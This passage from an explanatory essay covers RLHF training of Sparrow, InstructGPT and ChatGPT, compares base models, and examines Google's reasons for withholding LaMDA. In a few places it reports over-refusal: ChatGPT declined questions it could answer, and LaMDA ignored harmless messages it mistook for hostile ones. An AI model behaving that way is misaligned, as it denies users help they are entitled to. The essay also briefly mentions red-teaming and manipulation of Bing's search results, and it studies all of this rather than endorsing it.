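Reinforcement learning can go wrong if the model finds one kind of response that scores well and produces it constantly. DeepMind therefore added a penalty that grows as Sparrow's probabilities for the next token move further from those of the starting model. With this penalty, training favors a change only if it increases the reward by more than the penalty.

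### Choosing among eight answers

DeepMind also used the reward models for reranking. For each reply, Sparrow writes four answers directly. It then writes two search queries, takes two results from each, and writes one answer from each result. The user sees whichever of the eight scores highest on this formula:

e^*p* / (e^*p* + e^*m*) × (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *p* is the response's preference score, *m* is the average preference score, and each *r* is the estimated probability that the response follows one of the *n* rules. The first part is the probability that a rater would prefer this response to an average one. The second part is the geometric mean of the rule scores, which is low if any score is close to zero.

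Suppose there are only two rules and the average preference score is 0:

| Response | Preference score | First part | Rule scores | Second part | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 and 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

Raters would probably like A better, but it has an 80% chance of breaking the second rule, so the user sees B.

A longer list of rules makes the formula less strict. If there were 23 rules and both responses scored 0.95 on all the others, A would win by 0.78 to 0.59, because its one bad score would be averaged with 22 good ones. A safety filter like LaMDA's with a threshold above 0.20 would still have removed A.

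### How well Sparrow worked

When testers tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, the version with both reinforcement learning and reranking did so in 8% of conversations. According to DeepMind, the original prompted model did so about three times as often. The test covered only the 18 specific prohibitions.

When Sparrow answered a factual question and supplied evidence, participants judged the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. Chinchilla scored 61% with a prompt that made it search every time. Much of the improvement came from reranking, in which the model chose among eight answers. With reranking, the prompted Chinchilla reached 71%, and a version trained only by imitation reached 76%. The difference between 76% and 78% is within the margin of error, so reinforcement learning added little on this measure. But combining reinforcement learning with reranking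 gave the best overall results on the two main tests, which measured how often people preferred a model's responses and how often it broke the rules.

Since sources can be wrong, Glaese and colleagues also checked 100 ordinary conversations themselves and judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. They had not asked participants to provoke mistakes, and they added that anyone looking for errors would easily find them. Sparrow was better at deciding when to look something up. Its choices matched participants' judgments about whether an answer needed evidence more than 90% of the time.

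Training did not help with the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. DeepMind suggested several reasons. Sparrow could often find a web page that seemed to support a medical claim or a stereotype. Many of the people choosing preferred responses had never worked on the rules, so they might have rewarded violations without realising it. DeepMind had also limited data collection on some rules to protect participants from distressing material. But a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind collected 1,168 ratings for the medical-advice rule and only 517 for the rule against threats, which is not among the rules that training failed to help.

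The goals of pleasing people and following the rules also conflicted. A chatbot that answers every question with "I can't answer that" will never break a rule, but nobody will want to use it. When DeepMind trained a version on preferences alone, people liked its responses much more than the prompted model's, but it broke more rules. Adding the rule model reduced violations, and so did training on hostile questions. Doing both gave the fewest violations, and people still clearly preferred the result to the prompted model. The AI company Anthropic had found a similar conflict in its own assistant earlier that year.

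Reinforcement learning made Sparrow more likely to give stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions. DeepMind tested it with questions about people from different social groups, and some of the questions did not contain enough information to answer. The prompted model answered these correctly 87% of the time, usually by admitting that it didn't know. After reinforcement learning, the figure fell to 65%, and the wrong answers tended to follow stereotypes. Sparrow's rule against stereotyping did not prevent this, because each answer could look harmless by itself.

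### InstructGPT

OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 when it began work on InstructGPT, so it knew what customers wanted from a language model. Most of the training prompts in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) came from people trying early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Typical requests were for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career, or a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. In a sample of the prompts, 46% were requests to write something, 11% were requests for ideas, and only 8% were for chat.

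OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps.

**Demonstrations.** The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning.

**Comparisons.** For each prompt in another set of about 33,000, contractors ranked four to nine responses from best to worst. Ranking is efficient because it compares every pair at once, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

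**Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote responses to 31,000 new prompts, with no human labels, and OpenAI adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model. As with Sparrow, there was a penalty for drift. For each response, the training maximised

reward − *β* × log(new probability / starting probability)

where the two probabilities are how likely the response is under the current model and under the model from the demonstration step. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If *β* were 0.1, a response that had become 20 times as likely would lose about 0.3. OpenAI also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at tasks such as translation. This recovered most of the lost ability.

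In the best-known result, contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

Much of the small model's advantage over the large one came from attempting the task at all, not from greater knowledge. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 responded with three more story requests, while InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 did better when its prompt included examples of instructions and good answers, but contractors still preferred the large InstructGPT to it 71% of the time.

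Ouyang and colleagues also tested the full InstructGPT against a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations, and contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. This test gives better evidence than the one against GPT-3 that the last two steps, comparisons and reinforcement learning, helped, because both models in it had already learned to follow instructions.

The choice of examples also mattered. OpenAI trained two more copies of GPT-3 on large public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples for each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these copies 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classifying text or answering factual questions, and such tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Meta had also relied mainly on public datasets for BlenderBot 3, though different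 ones.

The final training of the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, its base model.

InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3. When it had to work only from a text supplied by the user, for example to summarise it, 21% of its responses contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories before noting that there was no hard scientific evidence for any of them. It also would not predict what would happen to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this hedging by telling contractors to reward humility.

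A more serious problem was that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. OpenAI had asked contractors to put helpfulness first during training and left refusals for later work. When instructed to be offensive, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. DeepMind had built Sparrow's rule model to deal with users who gave harmful instructions.

### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

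OpenAI described only "slight differences in the data collection setup" between InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Most of them made the training data more conversational. Trainers wrote both sides of sample conversations and could use suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these conversations with InstructGPT's data, converted into dialogue. It also picked chatbot messages at random from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, generated several alternatives to each and had trainers rank them. It then ran reinforcement learning and repeated the process several times.

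The base model was also newer than GPT-3. OpenAI had now tried to train the model to refuse inappropriate requests, with a separate filter to catch some of what got through.

OpenAI was fairly open about what this training had failed to fix. Trainers tended to prefer longer answers that looked more thorough, so ChatGPT was wordy. Training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. Demonstrations could even encourage it to make things up, because a trainer who wrote down a fact the model had never learned was teaching it to state things it had no basis for.

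OpenAI never published a full technical paper on the original ChatGPT. The launch post does not include test results or the number of trainers, demonstrations or comparisons. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of ChatGPT's improvement over InstructGPT came from the new conversations, the newer base model or more data.

OpenAI later released part of its instructions to the people rating responses, covering only political and controversial subjects. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explained that these reviewers followed written guidelines and met with the company's staff every week. Some guidelines were specific, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and others were broad, such as avoiding positions on controversial topics. The released part allowed ChatGPT to write an argument for using more fossil fuels, but not to argue for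 genocide or terrorism in its own voice, according to Fortune (2023). The guidelines dated from July 2022, and OpenAI revised them in December after seeing how people used ChatGPT.

OpenAI has since become more open about the behaviour it wants from its models. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the principles it trains them to follow, though the public version may leave out some details. The document does not fill the gaps in what is known about the 2022 model.

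### How close were they?

| | Sparrow | ChatGPT at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | GPT-3.5 series, size undisclosed |
| Main task | Answering factual questions | General assistance, including writing and code |
| Examples to imitate | The model's own best responses | Conversations written by trainers, plus InstructGPT's data |
| Preference comparisons | About 73,000 | Undisclosed |
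| Safety | A reward model for 23 written rules | Reviewer guidelines, training to refuse, and a separate filter |
| Web search | Yes, with the evidence shown to the user | No |
| Published test results | Preferences, rule-breaking, evidence and bias | None |

DeepMind and OpenAI used the same family of methods, though DeepMind's version was in some ways more elaborate because it added self-play, a separate model for the rules and reranking of every answer. Sparrow could also look up recent events and show its source, which ChatGPT could not do.

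DeepMind had trained Sparrow for a much narrower job than ChatGPT's. Its main tests used factual questions, many of them from a Reddit forum, and the evidence shown to the user was a single extract of up to 500 characters. Sparrow often copied from that extract word for word. ChatGPT's training data included InstructGPT's prompts, so it had been trained on the kinds of stories, lists and rewrites that customers had been requesting. Sparrow's rules also look stricter than the guidelines OpenAI released. They required it to send users elsewhere for medical or legal advice and never let it claim to have an opinion. A user might have preferred Sparrow for a question about the International Space Station but would probably have chosen ChatGPT for a cover letter.

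Neither company published a direct comparison, and the different base models would make one hard to interpret. But DeepMind had built a working chatbot with RLHF and published a detailed account of how to do it before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI was not the only company with the method.

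## Does weaker feedback training explain the difference?

Weaker feedback training probably explains only part of the difference. LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 lacked the preference comparisons and reinforcement learning used to train ChatGPT, but they also had weaker base models, and their makers had trained them more for conversation than for carrying out requests. Any of these could have made them worse assistants. Comparisons with other models can partly separate these causes.

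### The base models

Google researchers ran the most direct comparison of LaMDA with OpenAI's models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave several large models the same arithmetic and common-sense problems. Each prompt began with a few solved examples, eight for most of the arithmetic tests. The examples gave only the answers in one version and also spelled out the reasoning in the other, which the researchers called chain-of-thought prompting. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, which makes 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11.

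Two of the models, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002, came from OpenAI. Code-davinci-002 was a base model trained on text and computer code. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by training it further on responses that people had rated highly. Wei and colleagues presumed that text-davinci-002 was the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, but it belonged to the newer GPT-3.5 series, like the model behind ChatGPT. Google's PaLM, like code-davinci-002, was a base model.

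| Share of problems solved | LaMDA (137 billion parameters) | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | PaLM (540 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems, examples with answers only | 6.5% | 15.6% | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| The same problems, examples with reasoning | 14.3% | 46.9% | 63.1% | 56.9% |
| One-step arithmetic, with reasoning | 76.2% | 88.8% | 91.8% | 94.1% |
| Working out dates, with reasoning | 26.8% | 52.1% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
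| Common-sense multiple choice, with reasoning | 57.9% | 73.5% | 77.9% | 79.9% |
| Yes-or-no questions that take several steps, with reasoning | 65.4% | 65.4% | 73.2% | 77.8% |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, with reasoning | 85.8% | 82.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |

When the examples included reasoning, text-davinci-002 solved more than three times as many of the maths word problems as LaMDA. Human feedback is very unlikely to be the reason, because OpenAI's base model and PaLM both did even better without it. If anything, OpenAI's further training made its model worse at maths.

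Size doesn't explain the gap. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, less than half as big as LaMDA, solved 29.9% of the same problems. Giving LaMDA a calculator raised its score only to 17.8%, so arithmetic mistakes weren't its only problem. Wei and colleagues read 50 of its wrong answers and found serious failures of understanding or coherence in 54% of them.

The training data is a more likely cause. Half of LaMDA's data came from conversations on public forums, while OpenAI had trained its newer models on a mixture of text and code. Many researchers suspect that training on code teaches a model to reason in steps, but the evidence is thin. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he knew of no public experiments on the question.

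LaMDA tied with text-davinci-002 on the yes-or-no questions and beat it on sport, but was behind on some other questions. A user who wanted to talk about football might not have noticed that LaMDA was weaker, but one who asked for a week's meals on a fixed budget probably would have.

Meta's base model had a similar weakness. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a Stanford project, tested 30 models under the same conditions, with five solved examples in most prompts. The models included OPT-175B, the starting point for BlenderBot 3, but not BlenderBot 3 itself. On a set of artificial reasoning puzzles written in plain English, OPT-175B scored 29.4%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had feedback training, scored 65.1%, and the company's base model, code-davinci-002, again did better, with 72.7%. Yet OPT-175B was among the best models in the study at its pre-training task, predicting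 the next piece of text, when tested on three large collections of writing.

Feedback probably did matter for truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods on which Galactica had done badly, text-davinci-002 scored 62.0% and the runner-up, a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, scored 36.2%. According to the Stanford researchers, these were the only two large models in the study that had been trained to follow instructions. Anthropic's model also ranked in the top three for overall accuracy, ahead of nearly all the larger models. The researchers took this as a sign that training on instructions brings broad benefits, although the systems also differed in their base models and data.

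These tests probably understate what feedback training does for ordinary users, because the researchers wrote careful prompts. OPT-175B chose the right ending for a passage 79.1% of the time when the researchers put each possible ending in a separate prompt, but only 30.2% of the time when they listed all four together, as in a multiple-choice exam. Guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's two models also scored 11 or 12 percentage points lower on maths problems in the Stanford tests than in Google's, and different prompts are a likely reason. Researchers can look for the format that suits a model, but ordinary users don't type eight solved examples into a chatbot before asking a question.

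Weak base models therefore explain a good deal about LaMDA and BlenderBot 3, but less about the companies that made them. Google had PaLM by 2022 and could have built a chatbot on it. PaLM beat text-davinci-002 on every test in the table. Meta had no base model as good, but it could have got more out of OPT-175B. When it later trained that model on a large collection of instructions, the new version did much better than the original on four sets of tests.

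### Conversation or tasks

Google and Meta also had different goals from OpenAI. Google rated LaMDA's responses on how interesting they were, and Meta tested BlenderBot 3 largely on whether people enjoyed talking to it. Schulman told Patel that LaMDA looked "really good at chat" in Google's paper, but mostly for fun uses, such as having the model take on a persona, rather than for helping him tidy up his code.

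Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter asking a landlord to return an $800 deposit. A sociable chatbot might sympathise, mention that some places require landlords to pay interest on deposits, and ask how long the tenant had lived there. A more useful one would write the letter, with the amount, a deadline for payment, and blanks for the address and dates. Raters might give the two replies these (invented) probabilities under LaMDA's formula:

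| Reply | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy, a fact and a question | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 4.20 |
| The letter | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.85 |

When a tenant asks for a letter about a deposit, a sociable reply scores higher than the letter because the letter is dull. Google could have fixed this by adding a label for helpfulness, without any reinforcement learning. Companies choose what to reward separately from how to train, so one could have used RLHF to build a charming chatbot that never wrote a letter.

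Training on tasks also helps a model with tasks that aren't in the data. Long Ouyang, lead author of the InstructGPT paper, told the AI software company Arize that the model had learned from such a wide variety of tasks that it could handle new ones. For example, he thought its training had probably never included a request for a story in French about frogs.

Still, the conversational format was useful to OpenAI. With its earlier models, the people labelling data had to judge whether a continuation of a piece of text was good, a task Schulman thought was poorly defined. They found it much easier to imagine how a helpful robot should behave in a conversation. This made their examples more consistent, which in turn made the model behave more sensibly. A conversation also lets a user ask for changes to a draft, such as a firmer tone or a shorter letter.

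### OpenAI's earlier models

If feedback training were enough to start a race, one should have started before ChatGPT. OpenAI released InstructGPT in January 2022 and sold access to it and its successors through its website. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, recalled that the same basic models had been on sale for almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Yet Google had not changed course by early November 2022.

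OpenAI's customers did notice the models. Paul Christiano (2023) had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. Shortly after ChatGPT's launch, he pointed out in the comments on his post *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that applications built on language models were earning hundreds of millions of dollars. But these applications were mainly for businesses and developers, and as Heaven notes, OpenAI had never pitched the underlying models to the public.

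The case is less clear, however, because most of the models on sale had not gone through reinforcement learning. A reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* checked OpenAI's own list of models and found that text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating the responses that reviewers rated highest. People had naturally assumed that the paid models used reinforcement learning because the InstructGPT paper described it at length. The first widely sold model trained against a reward model was text-davinci-003, which came out only days before ChatGPT, so nobody can know whether it would have attracted wide attention by itself.

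So the muted response shows that a GPT-3.5 model with some feedback training could be on sale for months without starting a race, but not that a model with full RLHF could. Sparrow had full RLHF, but DeepMind kept it private, so it provides no evidence of how the public would have reacted.

### Better training or a free chat page?

ChatGPT differed from the paid models in two obvious ways. OpenAI had trained it for conversation with RLHF, and anyone could use it free on a simple web page. Because both changes arrived together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to ChatGPT's success.

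The people who built ChatGPT credited both. Schulman told Heaven that the model was not much better than its predecessors on standard benchmarks, but was "more accessible and usable" and quicker to work out what a person wanted. Liam Fedus, another developer, thought the added conversations had made a big difference. Leike also said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than the earlier models, but was easier to access and better at doing what people wanted. None of them offered a measurement, and Leike admitted that the team did not understand why it had become so popular. They knew the model well but had not foreseen the public's reaction, so their explanations of it deserve some caution.

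Schulman later gave Patel a more precise answer when asked whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. He said they could have come "decently close" if the service had included GPT-3.5. But they could not have done it in one round of training the model to imitate human writing. A person may write an excellent answer that the model can't quite reproduce, so he thought they would have needed either reinforcement learning or several rounds in which people edited the model's own responses. He also thought that adding a chat page to the RL-trained model released just before ChatGPT would have come decently close. That model was good at writing and poetry, but worse at sticking to facts and recognising the limits of its knowledge.

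Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well. One commenter objected that RLHF was roughly the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had prompted the equivalent of $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was itself much more capable than GPT-3, and that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were "way way weaker". He expected that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate good conversations.

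The results from Google and Stanford support Christiano's claim about the base models. His claim about imitation is harder to accept in full, because OpenAI's contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to a version trained only on demonstrations. But that preference was far too small to explain why one product had millions of users while another was known mainly to developers.

Part of the disagreement may come from two meanings of "imitation". OpenAI's demonstration-only model copied answers that people had written. Text-davinci-002 was also trained on responses from models in its family that people had judged best, which is closer to the repeated editing that Schulman described. Christiano was comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 when he called the benefit of RLHF modest. Reinforcement learning had likewise added little to Sparrow's score for well-supported answers.

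Users in the same discussion disagreed about what had impressed people. One credited the free and convenient chat page, and guessed that a journalist or investor would have found a cruder chatbot, made with imitation and clever prompts, about as exciting. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in several small Turing tests, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human. This user tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and quickly felt that it was better at dialogue, but conceded that the earlier prompts might have been poor. This is one person's experience, but it compares two models with closely related base models and suggests that the page was not the only improvement.

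A commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* suggested that RLHF may have made more difference to ChatGPT's worst answers than to its typical ones, and that companies decide whether to launch a product largely by how well they can stop it misbehaving. If so, benchmark averages would miss much of the benefit. The chat-based Bing is weak evidence for this. It behaved far worse than ChatGPT with hostile users in early 2023, and the writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but careless training by imitation could have had the same result. Bing could also search the web, which ChatGPT could not do at the time, and some users deliberately published pages to influence what Bing found.

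Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, could be a counterexample. Another commenter observed that people seemed impressed with it, although it appeared to rely mostly on prompts and training on role-play dialogue. The commenter thought its developers might also have used RLHF. If they had not, Character.AI would show that a chatbot could impress the public without RLHF, though as entertainment rather than for tasks like writing letters.

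### How far can imitation go?

A few months after ChatGPT's launch, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford tested low-cost imitation in *Alpaca*. They trained LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, to follow instructions without reinforcement learning.

They began with 175 instructions and responses written by people. They showed some of these to text-davinci-003 and had it write more until they had 52,000 examples, which cost under $500. Training LLaMA to imitate these examples took three hours on eight chips and added less than $100 to the cost.

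The five student authors then compared Alpaca's responses with text-davinci-003's, without knowing which model had written which. The requests covered everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With so few comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%, but even 43% would be remarkable for such a small model.

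Alpaca shows how much the choice of examples matters. BlenderBot 3 was 25 times as large as Alpaca and had trained on nearly eighty times as many examples, but few of them paired a request with a direct answer, as Alpaca's did. The two models never took the same test, and LLaMA was a newer base model than OPT-175B, so this doesn't prove that Alpaca was better. But it suggests that Meta could have built a more useful assistant in 2022 without RLHF if it had collected different examples.

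But it would have needed a source for those examples. Alpaca copied a model that OpenAI had already trained with RLHF, so it inherited some of the benefit of the human comparisons behind that model. Taori and colleagues also ruled out commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models to develop competitors. Alpaca is good evidence that imitation can spread the results of RLHF cheaply, but much weaker evidence that imitation could have produced them in the first place.

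The test was also lenient. Each comparison covered a single response, so it did not show whether Alpaca could keep up a conversation, and judges who read quickly may reward a confident style over accuracy. Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For instance, it said Tanzania's capital was Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974. This fits OpenAI's warning that demonstrations can encourage a model to make things up. The Stanford group later took Alpaca's public demo offline, citing its cost and inadequate content filters.

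### Bard

LaMDA got a public test on March 21, 2023, when Google began admitting people to Bard from a waiting list. Tom's Guide's *Bing with ChatGPT vs Google Bard* identified LaMDA as the model behind Bard. Bing was by then using GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model.

The early reviews were mostly unflattering:

| Date (2023) | Test | Result | Model behind Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | A few sample prompts, against GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude | Bard lagged behind both | LaMDA |
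| 22 March | Poetry, against Bing and ChatGPT with GPT-4 | Bard lost "by a lot" | LaMDA |
| 27 March | Several hours of questions, with no rival | Some excellent answers, some errors | LaMDA |
| 18 April | General use, against Bing | Bard was worse in nearly every regard | Uncertain |
| December | Accuracy, speed and helpfulness, against ChatGPT Plus | Bard was nearly as good, but slower | Gemini Pro |

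The comparison with Claude appeared in Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Bard lags behind GPT-4 and Claude in head-to-head comparison* (2023), which warned that it was far from comprehensive. In the poetry test, the business professor Ethan Mollick (emollick, 2023) asked for a sestina, a poem that repeats the same six line endings in a fixed order. Bard could not write one even after he asked it about the form, while Bing and ChatGPT got nearly to the end before losing the pattern. Liedtke (2023) reported the mixture of good answers and mistakes in *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test* for the Associated Press.

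These tests were small and informal, and most compared Bard with GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT in November 2022. Bard's loss to GPT-4 at poetry in March does not show that LaMDA would have lost to the original ChatGPT. Bard also ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and Google had had time to change the model's training since the 2022 paper. Google was already moving Bard to its PaLM models by the time of AppleInsider's *Google Bard*, the harsh review from April, so the reviewer may not have been testing LaMDA.

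The Verge published the December result in a review that APH Networks reposted as *Google’s ChatGPT competitor Bard is nearly as good*. Google had just replaced Bard's model with Gemini Pro, but Bard was still a free chat page, so its earlier weakness was probably in the model rather than the product around it. Gemini had both a new base model and new feedback training, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them LaMDA had needed more.

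## Why Google and DeepMind held LaMDA and Sparrow back

Google's executives refused at least twice to let the public try LaMDA or the chatbot it grew out of, and they may have refused a third time in 2022. They said they were worried about safety and false answers, but critics suspected they were also protecting Google's search business. DeepMind kept Sparrow private because it had built the chatbot for research, though by January 2023 DeepMind's chief executive was talking about a limited release.

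### Meena and LaMDA inside Google

*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, gives the fullest account of Google's decisions. Much of it relies on unnamed current and former employees.

LaMDA began around 2018 as Meena, a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer then working on YouTube. That year Google published seven principles for its AI work, including a promise that its tools would be "built and tested for safety". Its employees had just protested against a contract to help the US Department of Defense identify and track possible drone targets.

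After Google described Meena in a research paper in 2020, De Freitas's team asked to release it, even if only in a limited form. OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-2, giving a version to researchers but at first keeping the program from the public for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Google's leaders refused. According to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, they said Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had held it back for various reasons over the years.

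Noam Shazeer then joined the project. He had helped invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that programs like it would change how people searched the internet. They asked Google to open LaMDA to outside researchers and later to the public. They also tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month for tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA's answers, but executives would not allow a public demo.

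The public first saw LaMDA in May 2021, when Pichai presented two recorded conversations at Google's annual conference. In one LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto, and in the other as a paper aeroplane. Google's researchers had prepared them only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai, so the presentation was probably not the first step of a planned launch. The audience could not tell from the recordings how often LaMDA went wrong.

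When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave later that year, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but would not promise to release it. They left and founded Character.AI. Pichai evidently valued their work, but he preferred to lose them rather than commit to a launch. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

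### Lemoine's claim and the AI Test Kitchen

Google may have come closer to a release in 2022. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient, told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version at its May conference but decided against it after his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company.

The report cites no other source for this. Google had fired Lemoine after he published his conversations with LaMDA, and in his account he was the cause of a major decision. Google said that his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its employment and data-security policies. His story is still plausible, because thousands of Google employees had tried LaMDA by then, and Google announced a limited release, the AI Test Kitchen app, at that same conference. The app might have been what remained of a larger plan, or Google might never have intended anything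 bigger.

Google admitted small groups of Americans to the Test Kitchen from August 2022, and New Zealanders could register from October. Google (2022) told users that the demos were not finished products. One demo allowed conversation only about dogs, and LaMDA was supposed to return to that topic if users tried to change the subject. Users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google planned to use these ratings to improve later products.

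Google was fairly frank about why it had imposed these limits. It had asked some of its product experts to attack LaMDA, and they had found harmful replies that were easy to miss. LaMDA could stereotype people by gender or cultural background. It also sometimes failed to answer harmless messages because it could not distinguish them from hostile ones. Google added filters for sexual, hateful, violent and illegal material and for personal information, but said they had reduced the risk without eliminating it.

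The limits made the app safer but restricted what Google could learn from it. Users who could talk only about dogs, for example, couldn't show Google that they wanted help with cover letters. OpenAI also said it was releasing ChatGPT to collect feedback, but it let people ask for almost anything and so discovered demand that its staff had not expected.

### Which reasons fit the evidence?

Safety and fairness are the best-documented reason for the first refusal. Nemade worked on the project and spoke under his own name, and tests for the Test Kitchen later showed the kind of stereotyping Google had warned against in its principles. But an executive with other doubts about a chatbot could easily have cited "fairness", because the standard is so broad.

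The worry about false answers was also well founded. In Google's own tests, more than a quarter of LaMDA's factual claims had no known source. People who had used tools built on LaMDA told the Journal that some of the tools had recommended restaurants that didn't exist. Elizabeth Reid, a vice president in charge of search, compared such models to a child who thinks they have to answer and makes up something plausible. Google has more to lose from false answers than most companies, because people use its search engine to look up facts.

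Fear of another Tay explains much less. Microsoft released that chatbot in 2016 and had to withdraw it after users got offensive replies from it, including support for Adolf Hitler. Some Google employees worried that their chatbot would do the same. But Microsoft, which had suffered the embarrassment itself, still put a chatbot into Bing in February 2023.

The dispute over Timnit Gebru probably came too late to explain the decision on Meena. Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said in late 2020 that the company had fired her. She said she had refused to retract a paper about the risks of programs like LaMDA and had then complained about it in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. Nemade stopped working on the chatbot in 2020, so the decision he described was probably made before the dispute.

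The quarrel may have made Google more careful with LaMDA, though. Jeff Dean, then head of research, tried hard to show that the company still cared about responsible AI, and in May 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. Pichai presented the LaMDA recordings a week later. An offensive reply from LaMDA on stage would have been especially embarrassing so soon after Google had rejected a researcher's warnings about language models.

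Google's wish to protect its search business is the hardest reason to assess, because executives had little to gain from admitting it. Employees and others familiar with the company told the Journal that executives feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which supplied most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2022. The Decoder's *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor*, from January 2023, argued that protecting search probably mattered more than safety. It called Google's position an "innovator's dilemma", a term Clayton Christensen coined in 1997 for why established companies struggle to adopt technology that threatens their existing business. Even a profitable chatbot could leave Google worse off if it earned less than the searches it replaced.

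Suppose a search earns Google 5 cents in advertising and a chatbot's answer earns 2 cents (both figures are invented). While no rival offers a good chatbot, each question that moves from Google's search engine to its own chatbot costs the company 3 cents. Once a rival launches one, some people will take their questions there, and Google will earn nothing from them unless its own chatbot can keep those people, at 2 cents a question. A launch that would have lost money in 2021 could therefore have made sense in 2023, even if the chatbot had not improved.

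There is some evidence against the revenue explanation. Reid said that from early 2022 Google had internally tested search products with AI-written answers, especially for questions with no single right answer. This suggests that Google had not ruled out using the technology in search. But internal tests cost no advertising revenue, so they show only that Google was preparing for the possibility.

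Google also had to consider the websites it sends people to. If a chatbot answers a question in one paragraph, fewer people will visit the sites the answer came from. Google already had long-running disputes with news publishers, and executives said internally that AI answers must not upset website owners and should include links to sources.

### What Google told its staff, and what Suleyman remembers

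At the December 2022 all-hands meeting where Pichai and Dean urged caution, one of the most popular questions from staff was whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. According to Newsio (2022), they replied that Google had similar capabilities, but that mistakes would harm it more because people have to trust its answers. Entrepreneur reported that Dean contrasted Google's position with that of "a small startup". He also wanted to put language models into products where people would notice them. The Independent reported that Google had mostly used them "under the covers" until then, for example to recognise when someone searching might need personal help and direct them to an organisation that offers it.

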